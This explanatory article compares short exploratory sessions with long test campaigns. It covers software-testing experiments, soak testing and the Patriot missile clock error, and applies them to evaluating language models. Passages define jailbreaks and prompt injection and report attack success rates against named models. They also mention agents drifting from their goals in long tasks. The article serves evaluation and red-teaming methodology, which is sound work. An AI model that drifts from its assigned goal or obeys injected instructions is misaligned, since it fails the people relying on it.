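# Brief exploratory probing and sustained testing of language models: what each finds

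## What short sessions and long campaigns are, and four ways of testing for longer

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes do what their makers have tried to prevent. They give dangerous instructions, invent facts, leak private data or stray from their task. Testers look for such failures before and after a model's release. In brief, improvised testing, a person spends an hour or two with the model, tries whatever seems promising and writes down what went wrong. Longer testing either goes on for weeks, with each day's work building on the last, or extends a single conversation or task to hundreds of exchanges. The two kinds of testing differ greatly in cost and find different failures. Most of the terms for distinguishing them come from software engineering, where people have argued about improvised testing since the 1980s.

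### Scripted and exploratory testing

In scripted testing, the tester follows test cases written in advance. *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022), an international standard for software testing, defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. In a test case for a web shop, the tester might log in as a customer with one open order, ask for a refund, and check that the refund form opens.

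Exploratory testing doesn't follow a list of tests written in advance. James Bach, a testing consultant, defined it in *Exploratory Testing Explained* (2003) as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution", meaning that the tester uses the result of each test to choose the next one. He compared it to solving a jigsaw puzzle. People don't plan which pieces to try together, because the picture emerges only as they join the pieces, and what they see changes how they search.

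There is no sharp line between the two ways of working. In *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing*, Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017) distinguished five levels of exploration to help companies decide how to distribute their testing time. A "freestyle" tester gets only the product. At the second level the tester also gets a goal, and the third adds restrictions, such as which risks to concentrate on or which tools to use. At the fourth, a low degree of exploration, the tester has to follow certain steps but still chooses the input data. At the fifth, a full script fixes both the steps and the data.

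James Bach also argued that a script that finds no problem on its first run will probably find none on its second, so a new test would usually be a better use of the time. His argument depends on the program doing the same thing every time. Language models are usually what the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard calls non-deterministic, meaning that the same input from the same starting state can produce different outputs. Repeating an old test on a language model can therefore reveal something new, and a single bad reply is little evidence of how often the model fails. At a public model-testing event held by the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University.

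### Sessions, charters and debriefings

Around 2000, James Bach and his brother Jonathan were leading an exploratory testing team for a client with a large, complex product. Improvised work is hard to supervise, and they needed to know every day what the team had tested and found. They solved this with session-based test management, which Jonathan Bach (2000) described in a trade magazine article of the same name. The method divides testing into sessions, which are uninterrupted blocks of about ninety minutes without email, meetings or telephone calls. Forty-five minutes counts as short and two hours as long.

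Each session has a charter, a short written mission. One of Jonathan Bach's own charters was to analyse the View menu of a map program and report on areas of potential risk. He touched every item in the menu, spent most of the time on zooming, and found, among other things, that the program prompted for the second CD when that CD was already in the drive. A charter guides the tester, who may leave it to follow up an unrelated problem that looks important.

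Afterwards the tester hands in a session sheet with the charter, notes, bugs, open questions and an estimate of how the time was divided between testing, investigating bugs and setting up. The test manager and the tester go through the sheet in a debriefing, covering what happened, what the session achieved, what got in the way, what still needs doing and how the tester feels about it. When the brothers tried doing without debriefings, they got poor sheets and meaningless metrics. According to the records, over two months the testers spent only about a third of their time testing, or two sessions a day instead of the planned three.

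A campaign is testing of one system over days, weeks or months in which later work builds on earlier findings. A series of sessions becomes a campaign only if testers use the notes from earlier sessions; otherwise each session starts from scratch. Jonathan Bach expected anyone who took over an area that had already had a session to read the earlier notes and refine them, so that lists of functions and risks would improve over time.

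He also worked through a small budget. Suppose a team can manage 200 sessions in the four weeks before release, the product has 25 major areas, and the developers deliver two new versions a week. The team can then run one session per area per version. If some area needs more, the team has to run fewer sessions on another area or add extra ones.

### Red teaming and how testers score it

The term "red team" comes from war games, in which the red team plays the enemy. Red teaming a language model means acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who were doing this in the winter of 2022–23, just after ChatGPT appeared. Their job titles ranged from distinguished engineer to "inventory at a weed farm", and curiosity and fun drove much of the work. The paper described red teaming as a manual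 activity, but by 2024 CSET reported on several software frameworks for automating parts of it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field without consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of the practice, and people from cybersecurity may still take the term to mean breaking into a network.

Red teaming differs from exploratory testing. A red teamer who sends a model a fixed list of 500 hostile prompts, for example, is doing scripted testing, but a tester who improvises as a confused, honest customer is exploring without attacking the model.

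One message to the model and its reply make up a turn, and a multi-turn test is a conversation of several turns. Developers treat the two lengths as separate kinds of test: Anthropic, the maker of Claude, distinguished single-turn from multi-turn testing in its July 2026 safety results for Claude Opus 5, and added a new set of multi-turn tests on election integrity. A jailbreak is a way round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats them on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, and it is a far more serious find than a single forbidden answer. (Inie and colleagues use "universal" for something else, an attack that works on many different models.)

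The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found it in 66 of them. The rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so it is easy to misread. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Against Claude Opus 5, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Comparing the fifteen-attempt figure for Opus 5 with the single-attempt figure for Sol would make the models look about equally robust, but at equal numbers of attempts their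 rates differ by a factor of ten or more.

Published research contains mismatches of this kind. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 replies to each request, and the 31% came from a single reply to each.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues had eight automatic judges grade the same replies from two models, and the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's grades gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. One automatic judge rated the first model significantly safer than the second, while another tended to rate the second as safer. A difference of a few percentage points between a short test and a long one may therefore come from the grading, unless both used the same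 judge.

### What "longer" can mean

Advice to test a model for longer can refer to any of four things, and they work for different reasons.

One way to test for longer is to make *more attempts*, each short and of the same kind. This helps find failures that are rare but could happen on any try, since the chance of seeing at least one rises with every try. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request that gets through 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries. The rise can be steep in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt-injection attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

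*A tester who learns.* A hundred attempts by someone who has spent two weeks learning how a model reacts differ from single attempts by a hundred newcomers. The model may be the same throughout, but the tester knows more about it by the end. James Bach noted that, for this reason, projects often assign a tester permanently to one set of components.

*Longer single conversations or tasks* let material build up in the model's input. A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation so far, so its fortieth reply depends on thirty-nine earlier exchanges. The same is true of an agent, a model that carries out a task by itself in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given, needs a long task to develop.

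One way to test for longer is to spread the testing, even if it totals only a few hours, over months in which the system or its use changes. The developer may release a new version, the company that runs the chatbot may rewrite its instructions, or customers may start asking for things nobody planned for. In *Exploratory Testing*, a page on the website of his consulting firm, Satisfice, James Bach remarks that testers have to check whether somebody changed the software last night, a worry physicists don't have about the laws of physics. Such checks are called regression testing, which the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition says covers changes in a system's surroundings as well as in the system itself.

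An invented example shows how much these differ. A shop has 100 hours to test a customer-service model that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. If each turn takes one minute, including typing the message and reading the reply, the shop has time for 6,000 turns, however it divides them.

| What the shop wants more of | What 100 hours buy | A failure this could find |
|---|---|---|
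| Attempts | 600 conversations of 10 turns, by twenty testers who do not compare notes | In one conversation out of 200, the model invents a discount |
| Learning | 600 conversations of 10 turns, by one tester who plans each in the light of the last | A rare combination of order details makes the model refund the wrong person |
| Length | 60 conversations of 100 turns | After 40 turns, the model stops applying the 30-day limit on returns |
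| Elapsed time | The same 12 conversations of 10 turns, every week for 50 weeks | An update in week 31 spoils answers about warranties that had been right until then |

The twenty testers can expect to see the invented discount about three times. If it appears only in the opening turns, 60 long conversations give about a one in four chance of seeing it at all. The lone tester may also miss it, having decided by the third day that the problems are in refunds. Testers who finish within a month won't see the effects of the update in week 31.

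Real campaigns combine these ways of testing for longer. A team that works on one model for two months makes more attempts, learns as it goes, probably holds some longer conversations, and may well see the model change during that time. If the team finds something that a two-hour session missed, the extra hours alone do not explain why.

### Onset

Running more short conversations will eventually produce the invented discount, because it is improbable but possible in each one. The forgotten return limit, however, has an onset, which is the number of turns, steps or hours a run must last before the failure can occur. If the onset is 40 turns, no number of 10-turn conversations will produce the failure.

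After a day of clean results, testers can't tell the two situations apart, because they have seen no failures in either. As James Bach writes for Satisfice, a product that works for the five minutes someone looks at it "may fail five minutes from now".

The length of the run matters, not the length of the session. At a minute a turn, a 40-turn conversation fits in a ninety-minute session but takes up nearly half of it, and a charter that asks for a broad look discourages giving one conversation that much time. Testers can save some of the wait by starting from a stored conversation of 39 turns, but the model still has to receive the long conversation, and somebody has to guess which one is worth storing. Not every failure has a sharp threshold. Some may become more likely as a conversation goes on, in which case short tests will catch them occasionally, and more short tests will catch them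 more often.

Two practical questions remain. The first is which failures short sessions miss, and whether the cause is too few attempts or too little learning, length or elapsed time. The second is how an evaluator should divide a fixed budget among those four. The most useful evidence on both comes from comparisons that give each method the same number of queries, hours or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Software researchers ran time-limited experiments on human testers well before chatbots existed.

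## What experiments with software testers found about time-boxed exploration

Until 2007, the evidence for exploratory testing was mostly testers' accounts of their own work. That year, the Finnish researchers Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius ran the first controlled experiment comparing it with scripted testing. They had 79 master's students test jEdit, a text editor that already had bugs, and planted 49 more across two sets of features. Each student spent 90 minutes testing one set with test cases they had written in advance and 90 minutes exploring the other. Half the students explored first.

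In *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, Itkonen (2011) reports that students found an average of 7.04 defects when exploring and 6.37 when following a script. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so the researchers concluded that they had found no difference. Explorers reported 61 more defects of normal or lower severity than scripted testers did, but slightly fewer severe and critical defects (204 against 212).

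Students filed clearly more false reports with a script (2.08 on average) than without one (1.03). False reports were duplicates, incomprehensible reports and reports of defects that did not exist. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, suggest that a tester with a script may report every mismatch with the expected result without considering the cause.

### The cost of writing the script

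The students took seven hours on average to write their test cases. The researchers recorded this time but left it out of the main comparison, which counted only what each student found in ninety minutes. Including the time spent writing test cases, scripted testing took 8.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for exploration.

Michael Bolton, a consultant who has developed ideas about exploratory testing with James Bach, considered this by far the most serious problem with the study. In his critique, DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, he complains that the paper did not mention the seven hours until the eighth of its ten pages. He also asked what else the explorers could have found in seven more hours.

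Bolton was right to count preparation time. With it included, dividing average defects by average hours gives about 4.7 defects per hour for exploration and 0.75 for scripted testing. When Itkonen and Mäntylä re-analysed the data with preparation included, they found a smaller gap of 1.64 defects per hour, which was still a large effect. But the explorers probably benefited from some of those seven hours too, because every student had written test cases for one part of jEdit before exploring another and could try out the ordinary version beforehand. Someone new to the editor might have done worse.

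For *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) recruited 46 students, chosen for good coursework, and 24 practitioners from three companies. Half of the 70 did exploratory testing of jEdit, while the other half wrote test cases and then ran them. Everyone had ninety minutes, including any time spent writing test cases. The exploratory testers found 8.34 defects on average, and the scripted testers found 1.83.

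The explorers also found more defects at every level of severity, including 131 severe or critical ones, compared with 16 for the scripted testers. They reported 65 missing functions against 5, 62 performance problems against 5, and 44 technical defects, such as crashes, against 2. The groups tied only on errors in the manual, at five each. Afzal and colleagues measured how hard a defect was to find by counting the inputs or actions a tester must combine to trigger it. About 35% of the defects the explorers found needed two or more, compared with 21% of those the scripted testers found.

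A script written beforehand can find more defects. The 2007 students had tested the same features, with the same planted defects, as one of their two tasks. With test cases prepared in advance, they found an average of 5.36 defects in ninety minutes, roughly three times as many as the people who had to write their test cases during the timed session. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but lack of time to prepare probably explains much of the result. A company that already has a script, or will reuse it on every new version, doesn't have to write one each time.

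Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference in false reports, which seems to contradict the 2007 result. However, their experiment is weak evidence on this point because they give a total of 27 false reports for the explorers, while their separate counts for exploring students and practitioners add up to 44.

### Testing without a time limit

The year after the first experiment, the researchers repeated it with 51 students from the same course, with no time limit and fewer features for each student to test. The students worked unsupervised over a few weeks and reported their own hours. For exploration, they received a charter with the features to cover, some goals and general advice.

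This time the scripted testers found slightly more defects, 6.06 against 5.47 for the exploratory testers, but the difference was again not statistically significant. Scripted testing took 19.47 hours on average, including 14.12 hours writing test cases, while exploration took 4.58 hours. Itkonen and Mäntylä report 0.33 defects per hour for scripted testing and 1.49 for exploration. Scripted testing again led to more false reports, 2.90 against 1.84.

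| Experiment | Testers | Hours exploring | Hours scripted, with preparation | Defects exploring | Defects scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 experiment | 79 students | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7.04 | 6.37 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | 4.58 | 19.47 | 5.47 | 6.06 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 46 students, 24 practitioners | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8.34 | 1.83 |

*Averages per person. The features under test differed between experiments.*

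Scripted testing did better than exploratory testing without the time limit but worse with it. Itkonen and Mäntylä therefore proposed that time pressure hurts scripted testing more, because hurried testers can't make full use of the test cases they have prepared. They also cited an experiment with 179 professional auditors, in which structured procedures became less useful as time pressure increased.

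The hypothesis is plausible, but the two student experiments are weak evidence for it. Neither gap was significant, and the replication was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. Other conditions changed along with the time limit, since the students now worked without supervision on smaller sets of features. Nearly all of them did the scripted part first, so they may have known the editor better or been more tired when they explored. The experiment by Afzal and colleagues fits the hypothesis, but its scripted testers had to both write and run their test cases under time pressure.

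The replication also bears on Bolton's question about seven more hours. Students explored for between one and thirteen hours, and those who explored longer did not find more defects (correlation 0.025). Students who spent longer running scripted tests did tend to find more (correlation 0.446). The explorers may have run out of ideas early, or weaker testers may have needed more time to reach the same total, in which case the extra hours helped them but the correlation doesn't show it. Either way, the data don't support the idea that a novice who explores the same few features for seven more hours will find many more defects.

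### Skill, training and learning between rounds

Bolton also objected that most of the students in the 2007 experiment were new to testing. He argued that comparing methods this way reveals little, because novices would probably do about equally badly with either one. The experiment by Afzal and colleagues partly addresses this objection. Their practitioners had four years of testing experience on average and their students less than four months, yet exploration found far more defects in both groups. The median practitioner found 9 defects by exploring and 2.5 with a script, compared with 6 and 1 for the median student. Inexperience therefore can't be the whole reason the two methods performed about equally in 2007. The differences between practitioners and students were not significant, but with only 24 practitioners the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage.

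He also noted that the paper mentioned no specific training in exploration, but the students did have a ninety-minute lecture on it, according to Itkonen and Mäntylä, who used the same training in both years. The students got more training in techniques for designing test cases, but those techniques are useful for exploring too.

His objection about learning is stronger. In practice, exploratory testers may visit an area several times, using what they learn in a first reconnaissance session to plan deeper ones. The 2007 experiment gave each student one session per set of features, so students couldn't apply what they learned to another session on the same features. Neither later experiment fixed this. Afzal and colleagues deliberately gave each person only one session, to keep learning from affecting the comparison. That makes sense for comparing two methods, but it removes one of the main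 reasons for running a campaign.

Bolton also wanted to know how the testers had worked and thought, which the defect counts couldn't tell him.

### How testers recognise a failure

A scripted test case includes the expected result, but an exploratory tester has to judge whether what just happened was wrong. To see how testers do this, Itkonen and his colleagues recorded 12 sessions of eight people doing their ordinary work in companies, and asked them to think aloud. They then used the recordings to work out what knowledge had allowed the tester to recognise each failure.

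Testers used three kinds of knowledge. *Domain knowledge* is about the subject and the users, for example how customers do the job the software supports. *System knowledge* is about the product, including how its features interact and where it has failed before. *Generic knowledge* is what anyone used to software has, and it is enough to recognise a crash or a garbled screen. Testers mostly used generic knowledge to spot layout problems and error messages, while recognising incorrect results was strongly related to domain knowledge. Some testers also used their knowledge to choose the next test, for example by looking for a problem that customers had reported before.

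Testers found a fifth of the failures by accident, while working on something else. Just over half of all the failures were visible at once or took a single input or action to trigger, and the share was 80% among those that testers recognised through domain knowledge. Itkonen concluded that exploration could work well even for less experienced testers and was a good way to involve subject-matter experts.

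Managers had chosen these testers for their ability, and there was no comparison group, so the observations don't show what the testers missed. But defect records from three other product companies also suggest that non-specialists find failures. Of 4,923 defect reports, specialised testers filed about 10%, developers 17% and customers 18%. One of the companies had no specialised testers.

### Several hurried testers or one with plenty of time

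If different people notice different failures, splitting ten hours among several testers may be better than giving them all to one. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, studied this using data from the two student experiments. They compared 79 students who had a time limit with 51 who tested the same features without one, combining the results of exploratory and scripted testing. They counted each time-limited session as two hours, including instructions and paperwork. The students without a limit reported spending 9.87 hours on average.

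The restricted students had all worked alone. To estimate what a group would have found, Mäntylä and Itkonen put the students in random order 10,000 times and counted how many different defects the first two, three or more had found between them.

| Testers | Total hours | Different defects found | Defects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 restricted | 2 | 7.58 | 3.79 |
| 2 restricted | 4 | 12.07 | 3.02 |
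| 3 restricted | 6 | 15.11 | 2.52 |
| 4 restricted | 8 | 17.44 | 2.18 |
| 5 restricted | 10 | 19.32 | 1.93 |
| 1 unrestricted | 9.87 | 11.28 | 1.14 |
| 2 unrestricted | 19.74 | 16.98 | 0.86 |

One tester without a time limit found about 49% more defects than one with a time limit but took nearly five times as long. Five time-limited testers together took about as long as one tester without a limit and found 71% more defects. But the gain from each additional time-limited tester fell quickly, from about 4.5 new defects for the second to fewer than two for the fifth.

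These hours again leave out preparation. In the replication, the times for exploring and running scripts add up to 9.93 hours, so the 9.87-hour figure can't include the 14 hours that students spent writing test cases. The restricted students who used scripts also prepared, for seven hours on average. With preparation included, four restricted testers, two of them using scripts, would need about 22 hours, and one unrestricted tester about 24. The four would still find more defects, 17.44 against 11.28.

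Groups also produce more reports that someone has to read. With five restricted testers, only 42% of the reports were valid and new, compared with 73% for one unrestricted tester. The best group size therefore depends on how easily a company can weed out duplicates. On a score that gives equal weight to finding defects and avoiding useless reports, the best number of restricted testers was 17 if duplicates were not penalized and five if each was penalized as much as a false report.

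Mäntylä and Itkonen offer several explanations for the group's advantage. People differ in what they notice, work faster under a deadline, and stop seeing defects in a familiar area after some hours. The unrestricted students may also not have known when to stop. They had reason to continue, since more than half of their grade for the exercise depended on how many defects they found.

Some evidence supports the explanation about fresh eyes. At one of the four companies where Ghazi and colleagues held focus groups, a practitioner said that "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects". Other participants warned that a newcomer without the necessary knowledge could be completely lost in freestyle testing.

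The deadline may also matter. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an earlier study in which people looked for errors in requirements documents with no deadline. Three readers with two hours each found 22.5% of the errors, and one reader with six hours found 21%, so splitting the time made little difference. In an experiment with 54 people, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) found that time pressure made people more efficient at developing test cases and reviewing requirements.

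The data in *More Testers* can't separate these causes, because the time-restricted students worked in a supervised classroom, while the unrestricted ones worked on their own a year later and reported their own hours. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl found in *How many individuals to use in a QA task* that the best number of testers depends on the budget and on how the chance of finding each defect changes over time.

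### What carries over to language models

Nobody in these experiments tested for weeks on end. The students in the replication had a few weeks to finish, but they worked for about 24 hours on average, mostly writing test cases. Nobody returned to an area for a second round with notes from the first.

The software also stayed the same throughout each experiment and had no memory of the tester. An editor keeps track of open files and settings, but a user can't gradually persuade it to be more compliant. Earlier parts of a conversation can affect a language model's later replies. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about long conversations or about systems that change between sessions.

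Another difference is how common the defects were. In jEdit's search-and-replace feature, Itkonen and Mäntylä estimated about six defects per thousand lines of code, and an average student could find several in an afternoon. They warn that their results can't be generalised to software with very few defects, and they leave open which methods work best there. The same warning applies to evaluators looking for a rare but dangerous failure in a language model. For industrial practice, they suggest that it might work best to explore first to remove most of the defects, then use more rigorous methods to find the rest, though they did not test this.

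The findings about human work are the most applicable to language models. Evaluators should count the hours they spend writing prompts and deciding what a good answer looks like, because leaving out preparation can reverse the result of a comparison. Exploration's large advantage per hour does not apply to language models, because the students ran their scripts by hand, usually once, while a computer can send the same prompts to a model thousands of times and repeat them after every update. The time spent writing the prompts is then spread over many runs, each of which can reveal something new.

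Testers of language models probably need domain knowledge too. A tester may notice without special training that a chatbot has replied in the wrong language, but they need to know the right drug dose to spot a wrong one in a fluent answer. An evaluator who has only a few hours for testing could reasonably have a pharmacist do some of it, even one who has never tested software.

The argument for using several independent testers applies to language models only for failures that a newcomer can reach in a short session. People will try different things on a chatbot, as they did with the editor, so five testers should find more of these failures than one. But the 71% figure comes from students testing a text editor with many defects, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a language model.

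## Software faults that appear only in long runs

A ninety-minute session with a text editor can't reveal a fault that takes two days of continuous running to appear. To find such faults, engineers use soak testing, also called endurance testing. They keep a program running under load for hours or days and record how its memory use, speed and error rate change.

### Software aging

Programs can get worse while they run, even if nobody changes the code. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping a program at a quiet moment and immediately restarting it in "a clean internal state". They tried this at the telephone company AT&T on systems including one that collected billing data. *The fundamentals of software aging* (Grottke, Matias and Trivedi, 2009) traces the notion of software aging to 1995 as well. In reliability research, the term means that a program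 fails more often the longer it runs, but some researchers use it for code that becomes harder to maintain over the years, as *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) points out.

A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program takes memory for a task and doesn't release it. Suppose a web server has 8 gigabytes of free memory, handles 100 requests a second and loses one kilobyte on each. After ninety minutes it has lost about half a gigabyte, which nobody notices, but after 22 hours it runs out of memory.

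Fragmentation can stop a program even when plenty of space is free. If every second block of memory is in use, half of the memory is free, but nothing two blocks long will fit. Rounding errors can also build up when a program repeatedly adds to or multiplies a slightly inaccurate number. A restart usually clears leaked memory and resets running totals, but it does not undo fragmentation on a disk.

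*Detection and Root Cause Analysis of Memory-Related Software Aging Defects* (Langner and Andrzejak, 2013) reports that memory faults of this kind take a long time to show symptoms, and that people usually discover them only once the software is in use.

### How common these faults are

Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi classify software faults by what triggers them. *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System* (Xiao, Zheng et al., 2019) gives the definitions. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, causes a failure every time under a well-defined set of conditions. A *Mandelbug*, named after the chaotic Mandelbrot set, is hard to reproduce because its trigger is complex. It may depend on the exact timing of two operations, or cause a failure only long after the original error. *Aging-related bugs* are Mandelbugs that make a program slower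 or more likely to fail the longer it runs.

Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi applied these classes to faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions (*An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, 2010). Weiss, Gautham and colleagues report the share of faults in each class (*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, 2021), and these shares are close to those Xiao and colleagues found for Linux.

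| Type of fault | NASA missions (520 faults) | Linux kernel (4,378 bugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces reliably (Bohrbug) | 61.4% | 55.8% |
| Depends on timing or state, but not aging-related | 32.1% | 31.7% |
| Aging-related | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| Remainder | 2.1% | 7.8% |

In Linux, more than two-thirds of the aging-related bugs involved memory.

These shares cover only discovered faults, so they probably understate the faults that need a long run. The Linux figures also include only reports that led to a code change, which leaves out any bug that nobody managed to fix. In one Linux version with unusually long support, the share of Mandelbugs rose as the version got older, though the trend differed between versions. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the easily reproduced bugs became rarer while the difficult ones remained.

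Even if only one fault in twenty is aging-related, such faults can do great harm. Weiss and colleagues cite the Patriot missile system as a typical example.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not try to intercept the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a small error in how the battery's computer converted time.

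When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar system then processed only what it picked up inside the range gate, a small area around that point, and treated any object that appeared there as a Scud.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started. To get seconds, the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1, a number that binary digits can't express exactly, just as decimal digits can't express one third. Its registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The error per tick, and after 100 hours, was therefore:

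- 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds per tick
- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

This error alone shouldn't have mattered. Skeel points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both readings are a third of a second behind, the difference between them is still almost exactly right. But programmers had modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change was a more accurate way of converting the time. It belonged in about half a dozen places in the program, but the programmers added it to only some of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the result included the whole accumulated error.

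GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate away from the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in seconds | Shift in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. That happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100, so its gate was off by five times the limit. (The distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

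The rounding error explains why the battery failed to track this missile. A correct clock still might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Why short tests could not reveal the failure

The Army had designed the Patriot to defend against aircraft in Europe, where it would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for days. GAO mentions an endurance test, which the Army ran after the failure.

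Suppose testers had run a Patriot for an hour, tracked a simulated Scud, switched the system off, and done this a thousand times. Restarting the system set the clock back to zero, so the shift would never have exceeded 7 metres. It would not have caused any test to fail, even though the tests together would have run ten times as long as the battery at Dhahran. A single 24-hour test with a simulated Scud at the end would have revealed the failure.

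Automated random testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, would also have missed the fault if each input had gone to a freshly started system.

Short runs could not produce the failure, but they could show that it was coming. Israeli commanders recorded data from their Patriots, but US commanders avoided doing so because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. On 11 February the Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach the 50% limit after 20 hours. Army officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and had the software corrected, but they didn't use the data to work out when the system would stop tracking. They assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more.

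On 21 February the Project Office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have fixed the problem in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software, released on 16 February, reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

Testers can sometimes detect an aging fault early by measuring the drifting quantity instead of waiting for a failure. Langner and Andrzejak (2013) did this for memory leaks in Eucalyptus, a program for managing cloud computers, by comparing measurements from its runs. A Patriot tester who suspected the clock could have started it at 3,600,000 ticks. Both approaches require knowing what to measure or change, while a long run can expose a fault nobody suspected.

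### When a long run finds something new

A long run can reveal failures that fresh short runs can't if those failures depend on something the system carries forward from one step to the next. Engineers call this the system's *state*. In the Patriot it was the clock count, and in a leaking web server it is the amount of memory lost.

The build-up doesn't have to be gradual. Xiao and colleagues describe a Linux bug in which a computer woke normally the first time a user put it to sleep but not the second. Something had probably gone wrong during the first sleep or before it. A tester who restarted the computer after every sleep would never have seen the failure.

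If nothing relevant carries over, one long run is worth no more than many short ones. Let *h(t)* be the failure rate after *t* hours of running, and let *H(T)* be that rate added up from 0 to *T*. The chance of at least one failure in a run of *T* hours is 1 − exp(−*H(T)*). For *n* fresh runs of *s* hours each, it is 1 − exp(−*n* × *H(s)*). The two are equal for the same total time if the rate is constant, but they can be very different if it rises. Here are three invented cases:

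| Failure rate per hour | Chance of a failure in one 100-hour run | Chance in 100 fresh one-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | 63% |
| Rises steadily from 0 to 2% over 100 hours | 63% | 1% |
| Zero for 20 hours, then certain failure | 100% | 0% |

*A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that, in a mathematical model of leaks, the failure rate eventually settles at a constant level without leaks and rises as leaks accumulate. Short runs are better for finding faults that occur only while a program is starting up, because a hundred restarts give a hundred chances to see them.

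### State in a language model

A conversation with a language model meets the first part of this condition, because earlier exchanges stay in the model's input. Some chatbots also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, and agents can write files that affect their next steps. A failure that depends on this material, such as goal drift in a long task, may be as undetectable in short tests as the Patriot's was.

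The model itself doesn't degrade with use, as long-running software can. The software that runs it loads its weights, the numbers it learned in training, once at startup, and conversations don't change them. Without stored notes, each new conversation starts from the same state, however many came before. An evaluator who holds separate ten-turn conversations for a month therefore gets more attempts at testing the same unchanged model.

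The software that serves a language model can develop faults that appear only in long runs. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran the same small model on six set-ups for 36 hours each and found that memory use grew slowly in all of them. In the three main set-ups, it grew by 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Even the fastest of these rates would add only about 110 megabytes in a month, and users would have noticed almost nothing. Slower effects may take more than 36 hours to appear.

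Programs written by language models can also degrade as they run. A quick check that the code gives the right answers won't find a slow memory leak, for example. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports 48-hour tests of four generated applications, in which memory use rose significantly in most combinations of application and programming language. Some comparable human-written programs did as badly or worse, though they weren't exact counterparts.

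A long conversation is also less predictable than a long run of the Patriot. The Patriot's clock error depended only on the hours since the last restart, so one 100-hour test would have shown whether the system could still track a Scud. In a conversation, the model works from what it and people have already written, which can differ greatly between two conversations of 100 turns. Even the same text can lead to different replies. One long conversation without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the next will go well, so an evaluator needs to run several.

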